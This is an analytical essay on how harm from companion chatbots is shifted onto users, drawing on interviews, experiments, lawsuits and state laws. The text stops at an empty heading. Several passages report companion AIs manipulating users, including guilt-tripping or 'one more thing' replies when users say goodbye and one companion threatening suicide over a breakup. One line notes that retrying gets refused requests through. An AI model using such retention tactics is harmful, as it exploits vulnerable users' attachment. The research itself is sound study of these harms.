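Hagmann and colleagues, including Liao, Chater and Loewenstein, reported two more experiments in *Costly Distractions* (2023). The experiments involved 1,800 people in total and covered climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others about taxes and mandates. Those who learned about individual policies were more likely to suggest similar policies, to hold individuals responsible, and to donate to an organization that educates individuals rather than one that seeks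 systemic reform. But both groups learned about some kind of policy, so the gap may have arisen partly because reading about taxes and mandates made people think more about the system.

Others have looked for crowding out and not found it. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment with 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students, and another with about 625 Australian adults. In the second, participants rated eight individual measures, rated eight systemic ones or took a science quiz. What people had seen made no detectable difference to their support for climate policy or to how much responsibility they gave the government. However, Australian adults who said they came across more individual measures in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy, though they were also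 less likely to think that such measures could replace systemic ones.

This was not an exact replication of the earlier work. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments had to come up with their own policy ideas before answering, which may have led them to repeat what they had just read. They also list studies that found no crowding out. In one, people who had cut down on red meat for environmental reasons were just as likely as others to donate to an environmental organization. In another, remembering their own green behaviour made people less supportive of a carbon tax at first, but the effect reversed when they thought about how that behaviour fitted their values. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, therefore recommends presenting individual actions as steps towards a larger goal.

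Many of the published replies to Chater and Loewenstein's article argue that individual and systemic measures depend on each other. A tax, for example, raises more money if well-worded reminders get people to pay it. That is true, but it doesn't address cases in which a company offers an individual measure to avoid a systemic one. Chater and Loewenstein's 2026 book, however, presents crowding out as more firmly established than it is. The experiments suggest that crowding out happens when people think an individual remedy addresses the same problem and works reasonably well, and that honest information about the remedy can prevent it.

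Partial collective remedies can have a similar effect. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid gave health coverage to many older and poorer people, and political scientists argue that this weakened the campaign for universal coverage. A law that requires parental controls might likewise weaken a campaign for stronger duties.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how these loops could protect the arrangement and when they would fail. Suppose a chatbot harms 10,000 users in a year, and 80% of them blame themselves and say nothing. A tenth of the other 2,000 complain, so the regulator receives 200 complaints. It will require the platform to change its design only if it receives 500, so it doesn't act. If 90% of the users blame themselves, complaints fall to 100.

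So far, this shows only that the arrangement lasts. To sustain itself, it has to cause some of the self-blame. Suppose that only 40% of the harmed users would have blamed themselves if the platform had never offered a time limit or advice about healthy use. Users would then have made 600 complaints, enough for the regulator to act. In that case, the arrangement sustains itself, because giving users the task of preventing harm creates enough self-blame to keep complaints below the level at which the regulator would act.

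Now suppose the chatbot becomes more popular and harms 60,000 people. Even with 90% blaming themselves, there are 600 complaints, and the arrangement fails. In general, the number of complaints is

H × (1 − s) × c,

where H is the number of harmed users, s is the share who blame themselves and c is the share of the rest who complain. If H doubles every year and c stays the same, the share who don't blame themselves has to halve every year to keep complaints level, from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. That can't continue for long, so self-blame can protect a stable arrangement much more easily than one in which harm is growing fast.

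The other loops change different parts of the calculation. Resignation lowers c. If only one in twenty of those who don't blame themselves complains, the 60,000 harmed users produce 300 complaints, too few to end the arrangement. Crowding out raises the threshold, because a regulator or legislature with less public support for acting will want more complaints first. A market in self-control tools could lower c by persuading users that they bought the wrong app, or raise the threshold by giving sellers a reason to lobby.

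A single death can make the harm public even if users blame themselves, because someone else can report it. Suppose one of the original 10,000 users is a teenager who dies, and his mother finds the conversations and takes them to a journalist. A legislature that would have ignored 499 complaints about lost sleep may hold hearings within weeks. Political scientists call this a focusing event. Some argue that change tends to be more radical the longer a problem has gone unattended, so years without complaints may keep an arrangement in place but also make its end more abrupt.

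But public attention fades, and a legislature that acts while attention is high may address only the harm in the news. A suicide protocol, for example, does little for an adult who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot. If the new law consists mostly of warnings and parental controls, the shift onto users continues in a slightly different form.

### Resistance and a conditional prediction

In the example, a platform can produce self-blame fairly reliably, but there is reason to doubt that. Eckhardt and Dobscha found that consumers resist being made responsible. In all three of Ghasemi and colleagues' samples, people held the government more responsible than individuals for dealing with climate change, whichever measures they had just read about. Even the resigned people Draper and Turow describe want control over their information, so they have hardly accepted the situation as fair.

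Resistance threatens the arrangement only if it reaches somebody who can change it. The Nomi user who received unwanted fetish content complained to the company and then deleted the companion, which the company may have seen as just another cancellation. If most dissatisfied users leave this way, the platform loses some income but faces little public pressure, and new users may replace the old ones. An accessible complaints body that published its figures would make resistance more effective.

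The theory therefore suggests that leaving users to deal with a harm will tend to sustain itself when the harm is gradual, private and easily mistaken for a personal failing, especially if people believe in a partial remedy. It will tend to break down when outsiders can see the harm, or when the number of people harmed grows faster than self-blame and resignation can hide. Dependency in adults fits the first set of conditions quite well, and the death of a teenager fits the second. Unsolicited content is harder to place, because a user can save the message as proof but may be too embarrassed to show it to anyone. If this prediction is right, we should see legislators act on suicide and on sexual content for minors well before they act on dependency in adults, and dependent adults complain less often than adults who receive unsolicited content.

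## The evidence so far: how users cope and how politics has responded

The most detailed evidence on how adults handle harm from companion chatbots comes from 20 interviews that Eom and colleagues conducted in November 2025. They recruited through eight Reddit communities, including r/ILoveMyReplika, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/ChatbotRefugees, and did not pay participants. Participants had to be at least 18 and to have used a companion repeatedly. Their experience ranged from four months to five years, on companion apps, general assistants or both.

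Two researchers coded the transcripts, first staying close to the participants' own words and then grouping the codes into broader categories. They kept themes that explained something, even if only a few people had raised them. The interviews can therefore show ways that people cope, but not how common each one is. The timing may also matter, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o only three months earlier and losing a companion was probably on people's minds more than usual.

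### What users reported and how they coped

Unwanted sexual or violent content was the most widespread harm that had already happened. Some unwanted output was merely strange, such as false messages that a user had "unlocked" secret features. Safety systems also caused distress. The user who had felt punished by ChatGPT's blue badge called the pattern "digital redlining" and filed a disability discrimination complaint under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Another user ran into filters in harmless conversations about female sexual health.

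Participants' most common worry was addiction. One participant, a self-described advocate for AI, expected "catastrophic emotional consequences" if a platform or model shut down. Another spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after a Kindroid update. A third feared "AI-guided delusions", because a companion receives only what the user types and so can't check a distorted story against anything else.

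These people kept using companion chatbots anyway, and Eom and colleagues describe three ways in which they managed it.

The first was self-regulation. One man reminded himself that he was talking to a language model and made sure he could always stop. Others kept their role-play characters separate from themselves, withheld their real names, or asked for criticism because the chatbot flattered them by default.

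They also managed stigma, mostly by being careful about whom they told. One woman posted a screenshot of a conversation with her companion and deleted it within two hours because of the harassment. She has received death and rape threats. A therapist's own support group called the therapist "double-crazy". Secrecy protected people from this treatment but also deprived them of outside opinions that might have helped them judge whether the relationship was good for them.

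The last way of coping was resignation about privacy. Users knew companies were collecting intimate data but kept using the chatbots, reasoning that the "genie is out of the bottle" or that nobody would ever read their particular conversations. Eom and colleagues compare this to the digital resignation that Draper and Turow described.

### Complaints and views on regulation

A few participants had tried to get a platform to fix a problem. The Nomi user said that a lead developer told people on the forum they must have prompted the unwanted content themselves, and that the company deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. Another participant left Nomi because of how its developers treated complaints. A Replika moderator sent one user a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the system (trick it into breaking its own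 rules). After more than a month, OpenAI had not answered the disability complaint. These accounts are one-sided, and Eom and colleagues did not set out to verify them, but they are similar across several companies.

Most of these participants had mixed views on regulation. They tended to accept intervention over suicide or child abuse but to oppose guardrails that, as one put it, "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Some favoured age limits, though one of them objected to giving a verification company a name and birth date. A participant who worked with teenagers thought they would get around any age check. Several doubted that platforms were serious about their restrictions. One had found that pressing "retry" four or five times often got a refused request through.

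The people who rely most on companions want notice before a model changes, a way to appeal safety interventions, and someone to answer their complaints. They might well organize against a design duty that made companions colder, even though it was meant to protect them.

### Responsibility and control

Eom and colleagues draw the theoretical conclusion that responsibility "runs inversely to control": platforms decide whether a companion keeps its memory and manner, while users deal with the consequences when it doesn't.

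That description fits the GPT-4o users, but it does not separate bearing a loss from doing the work of prevention. Nobody asked the GPT-4o users to do anything, because there was nothing they could have done, whereas the Nomi user spent weeks on a repair that was the company's responsibility. Only the Nomi case is responsibilization in the strict sense. The two participants who ran models on their own machines are also an exception, because they had the most control and presumably the most work. The inverse relation holds between a platform and its customers, but it does not mean that giving users more control would relieve them of responsibility.

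Eom and colleagues also argue that stigma and privacy resignation make the process "self-reinforcing". Stigma keeps people from seeking an outside view, and resignation lets them acknowledge a risk without treating it as a reason to leave, so they go on managing the risk alone.

The interviews support parts of this account, but they do not show that the process reinforces itself. For that, leaving users to manage harm would have to produce the stigma. In the interviews, the stigma comes from strangers online, friends and support groups, and it would probably exist even if platforms prevented every harm they could. One participant accused company leaders of encouraging stigma to disguise cost-cutting as concern for users. If true, this would provide the missing causal link, but it is one user's guess about a motive.

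The resignation that Eom and colleagues documented also concerns data. Someone who has given up on privacy may still be furious about unwanted sexual messages, as several of these people were.

Participants also rarely blamed themselves. They mostly attributed their problems to how platforms had designed the product, which Eom and colleagues treat as a shared "folk theory of platform responsibility". If most users think this way, self-blame can't be sustaining the arrangement. Blocked complaints would be a better explanation. A company that deletes critical posts prevents other users from learning that their problem is common, and keeps the matter from journalists and regulators. But this requires continued effort from the company, so the arrangement only partly sustains itself.

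### The people who are missing

The larger difficulty is that Eom and colleagues recruited in communities devoted to AI companionship, so they mostly reached people who still valued it. The ways of coping they found are therefore mostly ones that let people keep using the chatbots. The researchers say that their claim about self-reinforcement applies best to users who remained engaged, and that people who left may have followed a different path.

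An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 300 users come to think that their companion is harming them, and 200 quit while 100 stay. If 10% of those who stay complain to someone outside the company, a researcher who interviews only those who stay will conclude that nine in ten harmed users keep quiet. But if 40% of those who quit also complain, 90 of the 300 users have complained. That is 30%, three times the rate the researcher found. The bias could also run the other way, if people who quit complain less because they want to forget about it.

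The interviews also had no follow-up. Each person described months or years of use in a single conversation, and people tend to make their past sound more orderly when they explain it. Self-reinforcement happens over time, so one round of interviews can suggest it but can't establish it.

Users can also leave one platform without giving up companion chatbots. The participant who left Nomi still belonged to the study's population, and less attached users said they would respond to harm by switching, especially if they could take their conversation history with them. Switching may push a bad company to improve, but it may also remove the customers most likely to complain.

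### Terms of use and the Raine defence

Contracts and court filings contain counterparts to the Replika moderator's reply that the user had probably caused the problem. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), in its March version, set a minimum age of 13 and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. This leaves parents to decide whether to give permission, but a parent who doesn't know that the child has an account can't make that decision.

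The terms became important after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that the chatbot had become his suicide coach and isolated him from the people close to him.

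OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. News reports focused on one passage, quoted by Futurism, that attributes the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules by using the service without parental permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also relied on a clause under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk, Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

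OpenAI did blame misuse, but as a fallback, in a passage that begins "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed". Its main argument was that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's position that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, expresses sympathy for the family and maintains that their complaint quoted his chats selectively. Defence lawyers also tend to plead every defence they can at this stage, so the misuse passage is weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers believe about who should prevent suicides.

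The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was accusing Raine of a violation for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The 100 referrals can support either side. OpenAI cites them as proof that the safeguard worked. But a referral helps only if the user acts on it, and after the first few dozen, the company's own system held strong evidence that this user wasn't doing so. OpenAI could have ended the conversation or alerted someone, which the boy could not do, at least if he was as ill as OpenAI maintains. Nobody can say with confidence whether either step would have saved him.

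OpenAI doesn't always defend itself by blaming the user. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

The Raine case has not reached trial. At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Other accounts count 12. In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled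 on the misuse defence.

That ruling, if it comes, could affect whether responsibility for preventing harm stays with users. If courts accept that a teenager who breaks the terms of use bears the blame, a platform can protect itself cheaply by writing more rules for users. If they reject the argument, leaving prevention to users becomes expensive for the platform.

### From a death in 2023 to the lawsuits of 2026

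Deaths made harm to users public and gave politicians something to respond to. Eom and colleagues cite a March 2023 Vice report about a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. His widow had made the case public. The mother of the 14-year-old who died in Florida sued Character.AI in the autumn of 2024, and the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a retiree who died after one of Meta's chatbots invited him to New York. The Raines sued in the same month. Reporting on their case, the Los Angeles Times (2025) noted that bereaved parents were warning others about the risks of chatbots.

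The number of lawsuits then grew quickly. The Raine suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, and within six months the coordinated proceeding included about a dozen. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle similar cases, according to AI Productivity. A settlement sets no precedent, so it eases some of the pressure on one company without establishing what the law requires of others.

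Eight of those came from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and rejects it with "Not so." OpenAI had announced those controls, among other changes, after the Raine suit. Within a year, a safeguard that depends on parents had become part of a state's case against the company.

In the eight October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states emphasize, to varying degrees, claims made to parents and risks to children. The states also treat the chatbot's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependency. Dependency is the slow, ambiguous harm that seemed least likely to attract official attention, though here the states use it mostly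 to support a broader charge of deception.

Federal regulators have also focused on minors. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children that covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. A federal bill proposed in October 2025 would have barred minors from using AI chatbots. The states have gone further, and by 2026 at least twelve had companion chatbot laws. All of these laws include suicide protocols, and most limit sexual content for minors.

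### Does this refute self-sustainment?

The order of events fits the prediction that legislators would act on suicide and on sexual content for minors well before they acted on dependency in adults. This would be stronger evidence if the prediction had been made beforehand. Anyone who derives it now already knows about the deaths and the laws, and can hardly avoid choosing conditions that match them.

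Leaving harm mitigation to users does not seem to sustain itself for minors. The harms that teenagers and parents failed to prevent led to lawsuits, the lawsuits led state governments to get involved, and platforms took back some responsibility for preventing harm. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s. But part of the response has shifted responsibility from teenagers to their parents, who now have controls to set and alerts to read. If those controls fail as often as adults' time limits seem to, the same legal and political pressure could build again.

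It is also somewhat unclear whether the arrangement undermined itself or something else ended it. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the states' claims resemble those they had brought against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, which ended in a landmark settlement in August 2026. The attorneys general already had a legal theory and a recent success. If chatbots had arrived fifteen years earlier, the same deaths might have prompted a much weaker response.

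The lawsuits allege harm to adults as well as minors, which suggests that the arrangement has not failed only for minors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, summarizes the motion to coordinate the cases. Only two of the eight cases it discusses involve minors. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

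Some adults have sued on their own behalf. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, filed a complaint in May 2026 over psychological harm that he attributes to several months of using ChatGPT. Tech Observer reports that he accuses OpenAI of failing to respond to four suicide notifications in 2025. Another plaintiff, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

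Whether a harm draws a legal response therefore seems to depend less on the user's age than on whether it ends in an event outsiders can recognize, such as a death or a psychiatric crisis. A 48-year-old's suicide can lead to a court case, but an adult who has lost a marriage and two years of evenings to a companion chatbot has no obvious event to sue over. The new state laws offer that person little beyond a reminder that the companion is a machine.

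Even for that group, the absence of a law shows only that the arrangement has lasted so far. Companion chatbots have had a mass audience for just a few years, and legislatures are often slow for reasons unrelated to how users cope. The public backlash over GPT-4o's removal also counts against the idea that dependent adults stay silent. But the protesters wanted their companion back, so they pressed OpenAI to preserve the attachment and put very little pressure on anyone to prevent new ones from forming.

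No one has yet tested the related prediction that dependent adults complain less than adults who receive unsolicited content. In the interviews, the clearest complaints to companies were about unwanted content and intrusive safety systems, and nobody described reporting their own dependency as a fault in the product. This fits the prediction, but 20 people recruited from Reddit are too few to establish it.

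### A study that could decide the matter

Eom and colleagues recommend following users over time, recruiting former users from outside companionship communities, and surveying users to measure how common each harm is. A single study could do all three. Researchers would enrol several thousand adults soon after they start using a companion, preferably from a general survey panel, and question them every few months for two or three years. They would need to keep questioning people who quit, although this is expensive.

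At each round, researchers would ask whether the person had trouble cutting down, was distressed by changes to the chatbot, or had received unwanted content. They would also ask whom the person blamed, whether they had complained and to whom, and whether they wanted the law to change. This would show whether harmed users stay without complaining, leave without complaining, or leave and sue.

Following people over time is not enough to show that the arrangement causes their silence, because people who tend to blame themselves may also be more likely to turn on a time limit. The researchers would need to offer a randomly chosen half of the participants a time limit and advice on healthy use, and offer the other half neither. If harmed users in the first group blamed themselves more, complained less and cared less about regulation, and the gap persisted, that would be good evidence that user-side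 measures help protect the arrangement. If both groups complained equally, that would be strong evidence against the self-blame explanation.

Another group could receive the same tools along with accurate figures on how often people override them. Experiments on climate policy suggest that such information can prevent a weak remedy from reducing support for a stronger one, and this group could test whether the same holds for people attached to the product.

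The study still couldn't show how many complaints it takes for a legislature to act. To find out, researchers could compare states that collect and publish chatbot complaints with states that don't, and see which act first to address dependency in adults.

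## Whether users have the means to reduce dependency and unsolicited content

Leaving users to deal with a harm makes sense only if they can reduce it. The British officials Garland describes first looked for people with the competence to reduce crime, and the same test applies to companion chatbots. Interviews show that users work hard to avoid harm, but they don't show whether those efforts could succeed.

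A user's competence depends on roughly five conditions. The user knows about the risk, has a control that affects it, can use that control when it matters, can bear the consequences of leaving, and has recourse, meaning a working way to report a harm and get it corrected or compensated. This list only serves to sort the evidence. It doesn't come from responsibilization theory, and other lists would be reasonable.

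Users don't need to meet all five conditions. Someone who can easily delete an app has little need for good settings. But knowledge, control and timing only help together, because a time limit doesn't help someone who doesn't realize they need it or who switches it off at midnight. Recourse works by making the platform act, so it matters most to people who can't protect themselves.

### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

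Most users already know that a companion chatbot is not a person. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research at Data & Society, a research institute that talked to chatbot users, therapists, developers and others. The users knew they were talking to a chatbot and found it comforting anyway.

Several state laws nonetheless require reminders that users are talking to a chatbot. In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may do nothing or even cause harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding brings people closer. A reminder could therefore deepen an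 attachment or make an isolated person feel more alone. The researchers also fear that it could prompt suicidal thoughts, because one young person who died had written of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. These are reasons for caution, not test results, and both researchers want studies of when reminders help.

Experiments suggest that labels do matter when people first meet a chatbot. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) describes two randomized studies in which 492 people had an online exchange designed to build friendship quickly. When the conversation was personal, replies from a language model created more closeness than replies from people, but only if participants thought a human had written them. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that participants who believed they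 were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner, whoever it really was, and wrote shorter replies.

Those participants were strangers who might otherwise have believed that they were talking to a person. Someone who has been talking to the same companion for two years learns nothing new from a reminder. But UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that some users don't know chatbots aren't real, and her team thinks reminders within the chat could help. A notice at the start of a conversation seems worthwhile for those users, but a reminder in the middle of a conversation about grief is riskier.

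### Noticing dependency as it forms

Users would benefit more from knowing whether their own use is turning into dependency, but how the conversations feel is a poor guide to this.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied "relationship-seeking" AI, which jokes, shows simulated emotion and acts as though it cares about the user. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to this behaviour, and added or subtracted it in different amounts to produce five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

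At first, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Over the month, however, people with warm versions reported more sadness about conversations ending, by about 6 points, and became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. There was about one extra person in this group for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When people also discussed emotional matters instead of politics, there was one extra person for every 11.

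These signs fall short of full dependency. The trial measured sadness about losing the chatbot but not difficulty cutting down. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers also set the schedule, so nobody could talk to the chatbot all night.

The results suggest why dependency is easy to miss. A user who notices that she enjoys the conversations less may conclude that she is losing interest, just as she is becoming more attached. She may also see no decline in her general wellbeing. After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended up very slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

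In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik found clearer harm in a larger experiment. They asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those talking to chatbots ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. However, people who confide in a chatbot because researchers asked them to may benefit less than people who seek one out.

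There is also good evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots with different manners. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, reports that 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. Talking to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also reduced loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

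Longer studies give less reason to think the relief lasts. PsyPost describes a study led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li in which first-year students texted daily with either a chatbot or another student. Osmonbekov reports that texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness, but texting the chatbot, which the researchers built to act like an ideal friend, did not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another study in which chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with a control group.

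*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke to the chatbot, how engaging its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these variations significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

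*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* gives some support to both explanations. It followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

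So companion chatbots probably relieve loneliness in the moment but do little to reduce it over a month or more, and may make it worse for some people. This makes it hard for users to decide whether to cut down, because the benefit is immediate and obvious, while any harm develops slowly and could easily have some other cause.

### Controls and the moment of saying goodbye

Users who notice a problem need a control that affects it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the model access to earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, so turning off the chatbot's memory may do little. Choosing a colder tone, which some large providers allow, should help more, but users have to choose it while the warmer version still seems more appealing. The default may not protect them either, because moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025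 was fairly close to that level.

Users can also use the chatbot less, but that depends on being able to end a conversation, which some companion apps make harder.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. On each app, GPT-4o played a user 200 times, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two people judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. In some replies the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it claimed to need the user or hinted at something worth staying for.

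| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% across the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation. These replies came after very short conversations, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which they could leave or stay. Those who received a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them "one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not.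 In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

The experiment shows that an app can weaken a user's decision to stop at the moment the user acts on it. It does not show dependency, because the extra time was a minute and a half and the participants had only just started using the chatbot. It also suggests that complaints will not reveal the most effective tactic, "one more thing". Only 4% of the replies to it that the researchers examined were negative, compared with 33% when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm.

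Saying goodbye may be harder in an established relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Some companions begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common such behavior is, but a time limit would be little help to someone who even slightly believes that closing the app is cruel.

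### The cost of leaving or being cut off

Dependency involves distress at losing the companion, so leaving is painful for the people who most need to leave. Platforms can also cause that loss without the user choosing it.

In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The company then restricted erotic role-play, and users' companions no longer behaved like the partners they knew. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reacted with something like grief.

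OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 caused similar distress. After a backlash, the company restored the model only for paying users. It later retired the model along with other older ones, so people who had paid to keep their companion had only delayed the loss. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of Reddit posts probably written by teenagers, one user compared an update to an unwanted breakup.

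Character.AI's bankruptcy threatened many more relationships at once. In October 2026, Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the deal did not cover the app. Users did not learn until December that a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, planned to keep it running.

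According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner if the court approves the sale, but accounts belonging to under-18s will not. Adults who want to keep their companions must trust an unfamiliar company with their private conversations. The standard contract that Character.AI offered bidders in November contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested.

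Some users go to great lengths to avoid such losses. In the Reddit posts, one user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and another had a panic attack when the site was down. Some copied old conversations into new accounts. But one user said that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion, so being able to export chats may not make leaving as easy as it seems.

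A planned ending could be easier. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month, and 44% did. Few felt worse afterwards, though 16% of those with the coldest version did. A month of short conversations is very different from a three-year romance, but notice and a proper farewell seem likely to help at least some users.

Users have very little recourse for dependency. They can report an offensive message, but dependency doesn't come from any single message. The GPT-4o protest was unusual because so many people lost the same model on the same day.

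### Why settings give weak control over content

Users can easily recognize unsolicited content but have difficulty preventing it, because platform controls change how likely an unwanted message is without ruling it out.

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the conversation so far and any instructions the platform has added. When a user asks for no sexual content or sets the relationship to "friend", this typically adds another instruction. The model still has the tendencies it acquired in training, and the character's description or an earlier scene may conflict with the new instruction.

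Suppose 1 in 100 replies would contain unwanted sexual material, and the "friend" setting reduces this to 1 in 1,000. Someone who receives 100 replies a day would then see about 3 such messages a month instead of 30. That is a great improvement, but they would still have only about a 5% chance of a month without any.

Rating replies is an even weaker way for users to reduce unsolicited content, because the platform may use the ratings only to train a later version of a model that many users share. Replika's chief executive said in 2021 that the company had fine-tuned its model on user feedback. In such a system, a user who rates flirting as bad may see no change for weeks, and ratings from users who like it can offset theirs.

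A filter can block a message, but the platform usually decides what it blocks. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) found that Character.AI used a basic keyword filter to keep slurs and similar material out of users' character descriptions, but they also found a character whose description called it a paedophile. It was still there several months after they reported it. In 2,078 Reddit posts, they found users complaining about both too much and too little sexual content, so no single filter will suit everyone.

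Platforms have stronger tools than users do. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal activity instead of giving it written instructions, partly because participants could not easily override the change by typing. A platform can also retrain the model or check each reply before the user sees it. The best control for users might therefore be one that they choose and the platform enforces. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (Issues in Science and Technology), for example, Jonathan Zittrain and a colleague propose that minors choose a role for the chatbot, such as tutor, which then stays locked for the whole conversation.

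### When users said stop

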